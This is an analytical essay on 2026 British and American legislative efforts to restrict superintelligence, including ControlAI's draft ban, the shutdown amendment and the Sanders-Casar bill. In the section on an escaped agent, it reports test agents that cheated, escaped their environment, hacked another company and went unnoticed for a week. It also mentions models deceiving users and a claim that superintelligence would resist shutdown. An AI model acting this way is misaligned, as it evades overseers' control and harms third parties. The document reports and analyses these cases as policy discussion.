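- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. In the meantime, she wanted researchers to tell the government what they were working on, and companies to report how they used AI and submit to audits.
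- Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench engineer, said nobody could enforce a moratorium. He suggested making the AI Security Institute a statutory body and legally requiring companies to open their models for testing, which they did only voluntarily.
- Lord Patel, a crossbencher, also thought moratoriums do not work. He feared losing medical advances and preferred to develop regulation alongside countries such as South Korea and Australia.
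- Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because people will always want to inquire and discover. He was more concerned that Ofcom, the communications regulator, already had too much to do.
- Lord Markham, a Conservative, was afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first. Even nuclear weapons had spread, he said, though they need enormous facilities that other countries can see, and AI is far easier to hide.

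Markham kept returning to a "one-sided moratorium", although Hunt had asked for an international one. He was also too quick to assume that a terrorist group could build superintelligence in secret. Today's most capable models need large data centres and the scarce chips that Goldsmith had described. Markham's fear would be much more reasonable, though, if training became cheap enough. Tarassenko's objection is harder to dismiss, because none of the five supporters explained how inspectors would enforce a ban.

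Lloyd's reply did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium. She described the AI Security Institute's work and its new role coordinating a network of similar bodies in ten countries. She argued that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and using AI, because its resilience depends on being competitive and it matters who builds the models. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, fairly took this as a dismissal of Hunt's request. Lloyd's argument answers Kidron's worry about dependence on foreign companies much better than it answers Hunt's. A strong British AI industry would give ministers more influence over what companies build, but it would not protect the country from a system that a foreign developer had lost control of.

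### When ministers expect superintelligence

On 3 February Baroness Berger, who by July was leading the ControlAI campaign in Parliament, asked when the government expected AI to surpass human capabilities. Lord Leong said that some experts thought it could happen by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. Eight days earlier, Lloyd had emphasised doubts about whether it could happen. The two answers are compatible, but they gave peers very different impressions of how urgent the government considered the matter.

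Berger then thanked Leong for indicating that superintelligence was expected within a couple of years, although he had not quite said that. She asked for independent testing of AI systems before and after release, and for a date when regulation would begin. Leong said the government would legislate where necessary but would avoid stifling innovation. Lord Ranger, who expected artificial general intelligence in the 2040s, welcomed that caution and asked how small British AI firms could win more government contracts.

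Several other questions went without a direct answer, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which would impose binding duties on the country, and Leong replied by talking about international leadership. Viscount Colville asked whether the government might copy a Californian law that makes developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks, and Leong replied by mentioning investment and training in AI skills.

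Berger wanted more than restrictions. In July 2026 she told Fortune's Kamal Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) does not quote her asking for a prohibition. Ministers were already offering investment, so they could agree with part of what a leading supporter wanted without restricting any developer.

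Peers raised the issue again in June, when Lord Holmes, a Conservative, led a short debate on the case for an AI bill covering every sector, according to Parallel Parliament. In July a minister told the Lords that the best approach was still "context-specific regulation", according to Westminster Brief. Narayan had taken the same position in December.

### The shutdown amendment

The campaign first tried to change the law on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) with a cross-party group. The amendment, which Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help, would have added last-resort powers over data centres and AI models to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

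The powers would apply in an "AI security or operational emergency". lgonza and the co-author describe this as a situation reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. In such an emergency, the secretary of state could order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system.

Suppose an AI system running in a British data centre began breaking into the controls of the electricity grid. If there were a reasonable likelihood of major disruption, the minister could order the operator to switch off the system, or the whole data centre if necessary, before any blackout occurred. But if the same system were running in Virginia, a British minister would have no practical way to enforce the order.

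The clause would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence, the danger that the campaigners fear most. Fairfax had told the Lords in January that superintelligent systems would not let people switch them off. If he is right, a shutdown order would come too late for such a system, though it could still work against a less capable one that was causing serious damage.

The idea of an emergency shutdown had a much wider appeal than a ban. Goldsmith, who wanted a prohibition, had raised emergency shutdowns for data centres. Markham, who opposed a one-sided moratorium, had said that Britain should look into kill switches and share any that worked with the rest of the world. A politician can support an off switch without deciding whether superintelligence is near or whether China would honour a treaty.

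NC12 would also have required the secretary of state to write a report on the causes and potential causes of these emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. This was a modest version of Fairfax's first request, because ministers could have concluded that the danger was small.

Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment, including John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, who had both signed ControlAI's statement. Even if all 11 had signed, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs on its list. Some of the other signatories may not have known about the amendment or had time to join, but the gap is consistent with the idea that supporting a specific power takes more commitment than endorsing a general request for regulation.

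lgonza and the co-author call the tabling of NC12 the first time that Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. This gives it too much credit. Any MP can table an amendment, and the Commons considers it only if the person in the chair selects it for debate. In early May, by lgonza's own account, the House had not yet considered NC12. Whether MPs later debated it, voted on it or withdrew it is unclear.

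The inspection and testing powers that the government proposed in October could help officials find a dangerous system, whereas NC12 was about switching one off. The order of events alone does not show that Sobel's amendment influenced the government. By October, Sobel had gone much further by introducing a bill to ban superintelligence, as Pinsent Masons reported.

### Ben Lake's debate in the Commons chamber

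Ben Lake secured a backbench debate on 19 November 2026. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

MPs had debated AI before, but neither Mohamed's debate in December 2025 nor one led by the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan on 8 July 2026 contradicts the claim. Mohamed's was in Westminster Hall, which is part of the Commons but not its main chamber. Duncan-Jordan's, on AI and its impact on society, was apparently held there too, and his opening speech, as published in Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026), concentrated on taxes, welfare and industrial strategy.

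A debate on 26 October is harder to fit in. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced that Lake would speak that evening in favour of binding rules, restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement, which sounds very much like the subject of his November debate. However, an MP can raise AI during a debate on something else, and Mansfield does not describe Lake as leading the October one. The claim is most plausible if it means the first debate in the chamber specifically on regulating advanced AI, but it would be wrong if it meant that no MP had previously asked for such regulation there.

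For the November debate, Lake planned to ask the government to introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", Davies's term for what Mansfield had called "superintelligent AI". He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. In his speech the previous December, Lake had relied on laboratory tests in which a model tried to deceive its users, whereas Davies's preview mentions AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States.

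Both newspaper articles were published before the debates they describe, so they report what Lake planned to say but not how many MPs attended or how the minister replied. Being debated in the main chamber did give the subject more prominence than it had in Westminster Hall.

Eleven days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs it was time for "a new conversation about AI". In the exchange, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he pointed to a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute.

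## The UK bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the shutdown amendment, used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel had argued in LabourList in December 2025 that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal.

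Sources disagree about the bill's name. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's motion as "Artificial superintelligence", and Parliament's later list of second readings calls it the "Artificial Superintelligence Bill", so that is the official title. Pinsent Masons calls it the Artificial Superintelligence *Security* Bill, which is the title of the draft that ControlAI published the day before Sobel spoke, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

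Parliament does not appear to have published the bill's full text. This is common for such bills, which Parallel Parliament says may have only a title and a short summary at this stage. The best guide to the contents is ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, whose stated purpose closely matches press accounts of the bill Sobel introduced. If MPs ever considered the bill in detail, the official version could differ from the draft.

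### A definition based on danger to the state

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by the harm a machine could do to the British state, whereas the Future of Life Institute's statement defines it by comparing a machine with people. Under the draft, a system counts if it can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Other abilities, such as proving theorems, matter only if they help the system do one of these things.

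The two definitions can classify the same system in opposite ways. A system that could only break into computers, but did it well enough to cut off police and army communications, would be superintelligent under the draft and far from it under the institute's definition. A system that beat every human at almost every mental task, but could not get past the security services, would be superintelligent under the institute's definition and legal under the draft.

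Campaigners doubt that a system could be vastly more capable than humans and still remain under their control. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, describes superintelligence as both vastly more capable than humans in every domain and able to evade their control. He seems to assume that the first leads to the second.

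ControlAI's approach has the practical advantage that no judge would have to decide whether beating the specialists in 16 fields out of 20 is enough. But someone would have to predict the outcome of a contest between a machine and the security services, and much of the evidence about those services' weaknesses would be secret. The draft also leaves unclear whether a dangerous system "can" cause damage while its developer keeps it locked in a secure laboratory.

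More surprisingly, the draft bill's definition does not require a system to act on its own. Sobel's earlier amendment covered systems that "can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The draft bill drops the word "autonomously". Read literally, it would cover an obedient military system that a hostile government could use to disable Britain's air defences. It might also cover a British system with the same ability, since the ban would bind the Crown. Parliament might well want to restrict such weapons, but they pose a different danger from the loss of control that Sobel warns about.

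### What the draft would prohibit

A person would commit an offence by intentionally working to develop superintelligence or helping others to do so, or by recklessly running the risk of either. Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system would also be a crime. The ban has no expiry date and no equivalent of the Future of Life Institute's two conditions for lifting it. If scientists came to agree that superintelligence could be built safely, Parliament would have to change the law before anyone in Britain could legally build it.

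To prevent superintelligence, the draft also covers what it calls precursors: computing power, certain dangerous abilities, and AI systems that do AI research.

The rules on computing power are the lightest. The Home Secretary could designate major suppliers of specialised AI computing in Britain. These suppliers would have to record which customers used it, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, what for. Any supplier who suspected a crime would have to report it. The draft sets no limit on how much computing power a customer may use, so a developer could do a very large training run if it broke none of the other rules.

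Four abilities count as precursors: hacking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, obtaining financial resources, and developing high-risk technology. The system must be able to do these things independently, meaning with too little human involvement to amount to real control. Ministers could add abilities to the list with the approval of both Houses.

Developers would have to take precautions against improving these abilities by accident. The Home Secretary would write the detailed rules, which would have to cover screening training data and avoiding rewards for dangerous behaviour during training. Developers would also have to watch for related skills that carry over, such as finding software bugs, which may carry over to hacking. Before making the rules, ministers would have to publish their reasons for thinking the precautions would work and were no stricter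 than necessary.

The draft bans automated AI research outright. Developers could still use AI to help design better AI if a person specified or approved the goals and methods before each important stage. The draft's definition of the four dangerous abilities discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but it has no such wording for research, so the work might remain legal if a manager approved every stage without reading the plans.

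### Punishment and inspection

An individual who broke the main ban or carried out automated AI research could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion, and a court could add up to about £2.7 million for each further day the offence continued. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the model and related equipment, and would normally have to order their destruction.

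Employees could be guilty as well as their employers. A junior engineer who took part would have a defence if they could show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft offsets some of this severity by promising protection for whistleblowers and a scheme for companies to report their own accidents.

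Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models. They could also bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, which would make it harder to train a model just to pass them. The AI Security Institute has no such powers, as Browne stresses in his RUSI article.

The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop using a system for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had done nothing illegal. This power resembles the shutdown power in Sobel's amendment, but it could be used earlier, while a dangerous ability was still approaching a risky level.

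Parts of the draft needed more work. The section on penalties for ignoring the required precautions cites the wrong subsection, which covers a minister's duty to review the precautions. Lawyers could easily correct that if the bill reached committee.

### Testing the bill on an escaped agent

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a useful borderline case. Sobel writes in PoliticsHome (*Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*) that AI systems under test looked for ways to cheat, escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the information they needed. One agent was outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to Fortune (2026), and by then someone had already reported the incident to the FBI. The Commons science committee raised the incident with the AI minister in its letter *AI safety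 and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), four days before Sobel introduced his bill.

If the same thing had happened in a British laboratory with the draft in force, the agents would probably not have met its definition of superintelligence. They had got past their developer and a private company, neither of which is among the authorities the draft lists. The definition depends on what a system can do rather than what it has done, so a prosecutor could argue that a system able to go unnoticed for a week might also evade the police. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the agents could seriously damage national security, and stealing test answers from a start-up falls far short of that.

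But they would clearly have one of the four dangerous abilities, because they broke into a computer system without meaningful human direction. Having a model with that ability would not in itself be a crime. If the developer had trained the agents to become much better hackers, it would have committed the main offence, even if nobody there wanted to build superintelligence. If the agents had become better hackers as a side effect of learning to program, the court would presume that the training had created a substantial risk of advancing the development of superintelligence. The court would then have to decide whether the developer had properly considered that risk.

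The bill would affect companies long before they built anything that met its definition of superintelligence. Campaigners would say this is why it covers precursors. Critics could answer that a law presented as a ban on future technology would in practice regulate current technology. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes that complaint about a similar American bill. The British draft is somewhat less open to this criticism because it separates superintelligence from its precursors, but offences involving either can carry the same sentence.

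### The national security argument

In his Commons speech, Sobel said that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He described it as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that might seize control of critical infrastructure or run influence operations. He told MPs that Britain needed to "take back control", borrowing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, and that a truly sovereign country could not allow such a threat to develop.

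He had set out the reasoning more fully in PoliticsHome in July. A country that builds a new weapon normally expects to control it. If Sobel is right that nobody could control a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods, the country that built one would be in as much danger as its rivals and would gain no military advantage, so a ban would not sacrifice national power. The argument would be much weaker if developers found a way to control such a system, because a government could then gain an enormous advantage by building it first.

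Sobel also cited Geoffrey Irving, who said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. His statement is useful support because he was until recently the chief scientific officer of the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body. But his "yet" implies a delay, and he wanted the world to carry out the plan, whereas the draft would impose an open-ended ban in one country.

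Browne, who was retiring from the House of Lords, drew on his years of work on nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that AI scientists today cannot offer similar reassurance, because they see no technical way to control a system more intelligent than people.

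His example supports a rule that developers must not proceed until they have shown that the risk is very small. It less clearly supports the draft's ban, which would remain in force even if they could show this. Browne had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, which allows for scientists and the public to change their minds.

He is more persuasive on why governments might cooperate. No state benefits from an uncontrollable technology that strips every state of its sovereignty. He therefore wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to ban it globally. But governments would first have to agree that the technology is uncontrollable, which is still disputed.

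### Enforcement, research and developers abroad

The draft's most serious limitation is that it does not criminalise activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, and most of the companies at the frontier of AI are American or Chinese. The ban would not stop a company in California from building a superintelligence with American staff and data centres.

The ban would have some effect on foreign-owned companies with British staff. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the draft applies when a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in Britain. A model designed in London could therefore come under the ban even if the company trained it in an American data centre. An executive in California who directed forbidden work in London could also be liable. The company could avoid the law by moving the project abroad, in which case Britain would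 lose skilled jobs and some of its influence over the research without anyone becoming safer.

Enforcement looks more feasible inside Britain. Large training runs need a lot of computing power, suppliers would have to keep records of their customers, and inspectors could test the resulting models. A developer could still lie about the purpose of its work or rent computing power abroad. Inspectors would also need skills that AI companies pay very well for.

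The bill could considerably affect ordinary British research. A person accused of intentionally breaking the main ban could not defend themselves by showing that they meant well, or that the work was a side project of research with another purpose. A laboratory that designs medicines with AI might have to worry, because a system that can independently design useful molecules may also be able to design poisonous ones. Companies that train AI to find weaknesses in their clients' networks would be at greater risk, since a system that can break in with permission can probably do so without it.

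Some of the bill's wording is extremely broad. Its examples of high-risk technology include vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which describes every car. Read literally, the bill could penalise a British engineering company for improving an AI system that can design a car by itself. A sensible minister would not write rules that did this, and the draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk. But that requirement applies to the minister's rules, not to the main offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Parliament would need to narrow the list before researchers could rely on it.

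Sobel and ControlAI answer the objection about foreign developers by presenting the domestic ban as a first step. The draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban with inspection and enforcement, and to convene ministers from different countries at least once every six months. The government would have to involve the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It would also have to report its progress to Parliament each year, and rehearse its plans for an emergency involving superintelligence.

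These duties would make it harder for a government to drop the subject, but they could not make another country agree. Sobel accepts that his bill might not bring about an agreement on its own. Baroness Berger told Fortune that global regulation "would be difficult" but must urgently be the goal.

Passing a law first would at least show that Britain was willing to follow the rule it was recommending. This might not impress the US or Chinese government much. Britain has few companies that could build superintelligence, so it would give up little by banning it and would have little to offer in exchange for a similar ban elsewhere.

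### The letter of 11 September

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that they wanted "a coalition of the willing". This suggests that Britain could begin with the countries that already agreed. Such a coalition would be easier to achieve than a worldwide ban, but it would offer little protection unless the countries with the leading AI developers joined.

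The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, and 15 were former ministers. They took a clearer position than people who had signed only ControlAI's original statement, which asks for binding regulation. The new letter endorsed a particular bill that the government had already rejected, so Labour MPs who signed it publicly disagreed with their leadership.

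ControlAI published the letter, but the full list of signatories was unavailable to compare with the earlier supporters, so it is unclear exactly how many people moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban, how many did not, and how many were new. Press coverage names five signatories. Four of them, John McDonnell, Lord Butler, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Foster, were among the supporters ControlAI listed in May 2026. The fifth, the broadcaster and Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Benjamin, was not on that list.

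Signing the letter does not show that all four earlier signatories had changed their minds. Goldsmith had called for a prohibition in the Lords in January, and Foster had supported a moratorium there the same month, so the letter let them repeat positions they had already taken. McDonnell had also gone beyond the original statement by co-sponsoring the shutdown amendment, though that was not a ban. Of the four, Butler is the most likely to have taken a noticeably bigger step by signing the letter. Any of them could already have favoured a prohibition when they signed the original statement, since it never mentioned one.

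ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in early May. If "more than 70" signatories means fewer than 80, and Benjamin was a new supporter, then at most 78 of the 93 signed the letter and at least 15 did not. The number who did not sign was probably higher, because Benjamin is unlikely to have been the only new supporter.

Some of those 15 or more may have opposed a ban, while others may have been away, missed the invitation or preferred to ask for regulation first. Browne had written in favour of a ban but was leaving the Lords, so his absence from a list of sitting members would not mean he had changed his mind.

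### The government's answer and 13 November

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, apparently before he had spoken, since *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes the bill as still to be presented. The article reported that ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach" and were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The government still did not support the bill after the letter of 11 September.

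This answer allowed for some of the draft's provisions, such as powers to inspect companies or stop a dangerous system, without accepting a prohibition. It also left ministers free to decide how much to do and when. On 30 November Burnham said that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but this did not commit him to Sobel's bill.

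The Commons was due to debate the bill's general principles for the first time, at second reading, on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament listed 28 private members' bills for that day and put Sobel's twelfth. Five of the 11 ahead of it came from one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch, and covered subjects ranging from tax reliefs to the Bank of England's inflation targets.

On such Fridays MPs have five hours, from 9.30am to 2.30pm, and they often spend most of that time on the first one or two bills. When the time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and any MP can block one by calling "object". Government whips routinely do this to bills that ministers oppose.

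MPs almost certainly did not debate Sobel's bill that day. There is no sign that it received a second reading, and it is unclear whether someone objected or Sobel had already postponed it. He could name another Friday, but did not appear to have done so by early December. Even with a new date, the bill would again have to wait behind others unless the government set aside time to debate it.

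## Campaigns in the United States, Canada and Germany

Two weeks after Sobel introduced his bill in London, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced one with the same aim in the United States. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the country, pause work on the most advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An American law would apply directly to most of the leading developers, unlike a British one.

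### How Sanders came to propose a ban

Sanders first tried to slow AI by stopping the construction of data centres. In March 2026 he introduced a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt new ones until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed it with him. The bill begins by citing warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies, along with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and its October 2025 statement. Sanders might have proposed the moratorium even without the institute's campaign. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee.

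By September Sanders wanted to restrict the technology itself. He and Casar announced their plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his Senate office. They said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also quoted Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their models outgrew the available safeguards, and noted that Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. They argued that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises and that Congress should hold the companies to them. But all three promises were conditional, so they are much stronger support for a pause until safeguards exist than for a permanent ban.

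According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, even if the bill went nowhere. The bill itself followed on 23 September. (MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September, but on that day the sponsors were still calling it "forthcoming".)

### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, proposed to cover AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned artificial general intelligence too. In the bill they introduced, a system has to beat human performance in most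 domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

The bill's definition is still much broader than that of the October 2025 statement, which applies only to a system that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Model M, the imaginary system that beats the leading specialists in 16 of 20 fields, would be superintelligent under the bill because it beats them in most fields, but the statement would not prohibit it. Signing the statement therefore did not amount to endorsing a ban as broad as the bill's. The bill's wording is closer to the looser definition in the institute's launch release than to the one on the page people signed.

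The sponsors' summary also does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. Some models already on sale might qualify if the comparison is with a typical adult, but the ban would take effect later if it is with the best specialist in each field.

A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it did everything else badly. Like ControlAI's British draft, this part of the definition concerns danger rather than general ability. Sanders and Casar's summary includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment. "Undermining" could cover far less than a takeover, since a government might accuse any effective source of political propaganda of undermining it.

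### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The bill's ban on superintelligence has no end date and no conditions for lifting it. Like the ban in the British draft, it would continue until legislators repealed it, even if both of the October statement's conditions were met. At least one of the bill's supporters gave a reason that would equally support a less permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

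The pause is a separate measure that would cover any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, whether or not the system is superintelligent. Model M needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but it allows companies to train them if they accept extra duties. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

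The pause would start at once. Stan reports that it would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on politics as much as on safety. The president nominates the head of a department, the Senate confirms the nominee, and Congress provides the money. Congress last created a cabinet department in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001. Legislators who disliked AI could prolong the pause by withholding funds, and a president who wanted to end it could rush through weak rules.

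Once development resumed, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A new board of experts would advise the department. This part of the bill resembles the licensing system Max Tegmark proposed in his debate with Dean Ball, except that it would cover development as well as release.

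### The traits that would make a system illegal

The bill's most far-reaching provision lists six superintelligence precursor characteristics, its term for characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to hack into computers, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them, including a system that a company used only internally.

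The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that leading models already have it. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the rate means "greatly" accelerating the research, but Schlangen points out that a system would also be illegal if it could automate the research.

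The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait listed in the bill. If they are right, existing systems would be illegal under the bill. The sponsors could reply that today's models automate only parts of the research and that the bill refers to the whole process, but their press release weakens this defence.

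This creates a difficulty for the charters. Once the department is running and the pause is over, a company might apply to train a new model for biologists. Biologists need software, so the model would be excellent at writing it and would probably also speed up AI research. As Schlangen describes the bill, a system with that ability would be illegal even if it was nowhere near superintelligent. The department could help by supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, as the sponsors intend. Removing instructions for making a virus is at least a limited task, but it is much harder to see how a developer could remove the ability to improve AI software and keep the ability to write every other kind.

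The bill's defenders have a serious reason for going this far, because a company whose AI had taken over its research might move from a legal system to a superintelligent one before officials noticed. But the sponsors themselves say that the traits they chose as early warnings have already appeared, and banning all of them would stop much more than a race to superintelligence.

### Enforcement at home and abroad

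An individual who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call "the corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Under the British draft, individuals could face up to life imprisonment, but companies could face fines and the loss of their models.

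Dissolving a small AI company would be fairly simple, but prosecutors might well hesitate to ask for the dissolution of Google or Meta, because it would also affect search, email and messaging services that billions of people use. The penalty could therefore frighten companies that only do AI the most.

Reckless violations would be crimes as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. A manager who approved a training run despite a clear warning that the model might acquire one of the six traits could be liable, even if the run had a harmless purpose. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had already built, which assumes officials would find it while people could still switch it off.

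The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Sanders compared the task to arms control in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their deep political differences.

However, the domestic pause would not depend on a treaty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an agreement. According to Roll Call, he answered that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good reason to prefer laws to promises, but it does not address the worry that Chinese developers would continue. Reagan, by contrast, negotiated before dismantling American missiles.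 Sanders and Casar could still argue, as the AI Futures Project does, that stopping first would show China that the United States was serious.

Donald Trump showed no interest in either approach. The day before the sponsors introduced their bill, he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Sanders wanted Trump to raise a ban with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an easier agreement with China, on basic inspections and safety standards.

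### Support from inside the companies and doubts outside

The sponsors publicised endorsements from several AI company employees, including Scholz. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These employees took a professional risk that celebrity signatories did not, because their employers were racing to build more capable systems. Their endorsements are too few to show what AI company staff in general think.

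Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the plan as soon as the sponsors announced it. He called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Sanders and Casar do not want to ban all advances in AI, and a model trained for medical imaging would probably be unaffected. But Castro's objection is partly valid for the rule on precursors, which could cover a general model that helps medical researchers for much the same reasons that it helps AI researchers.

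Brendan Steinhauser's criticism may be more telling, since he shares the sponsors' concern. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, and had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end what he described as reckless competition. He credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but thought a "more measured approach" was necessary. If even he will not endorse the bill, a Senate majority seems very unlikely to support it.

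### The midterms and the missing Republicans

By early December there was no sign that the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, had received a committee hearing or a vote. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

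Sanders also wanted to draw Democratic candidates' attention to the subject. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, as quoted by Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. The bill came out six weeks before the November midterm elections, and progressives considered the ban a top priority both for Congress and for Democrats who might run for president in 2028.

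Getting politicians to talk about AI proved easier than getting them to support a ban. In the days around the bill's release, two possible presidential candidates acted on AI, and both chose regulation instead of the ban Sanders proposed. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

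It is unclear whether any midterm candidate other than the bill's sponsors endorsed it. Sanders and Casar publicised support from experts and AI company employees, not from people running for office. Democrats won the elections, but voters had many other reasons to choose them, and without a group of candidates who had campaigned on the ban, there is no way to tell whether it helped or hurt. Sanders was not up for election.

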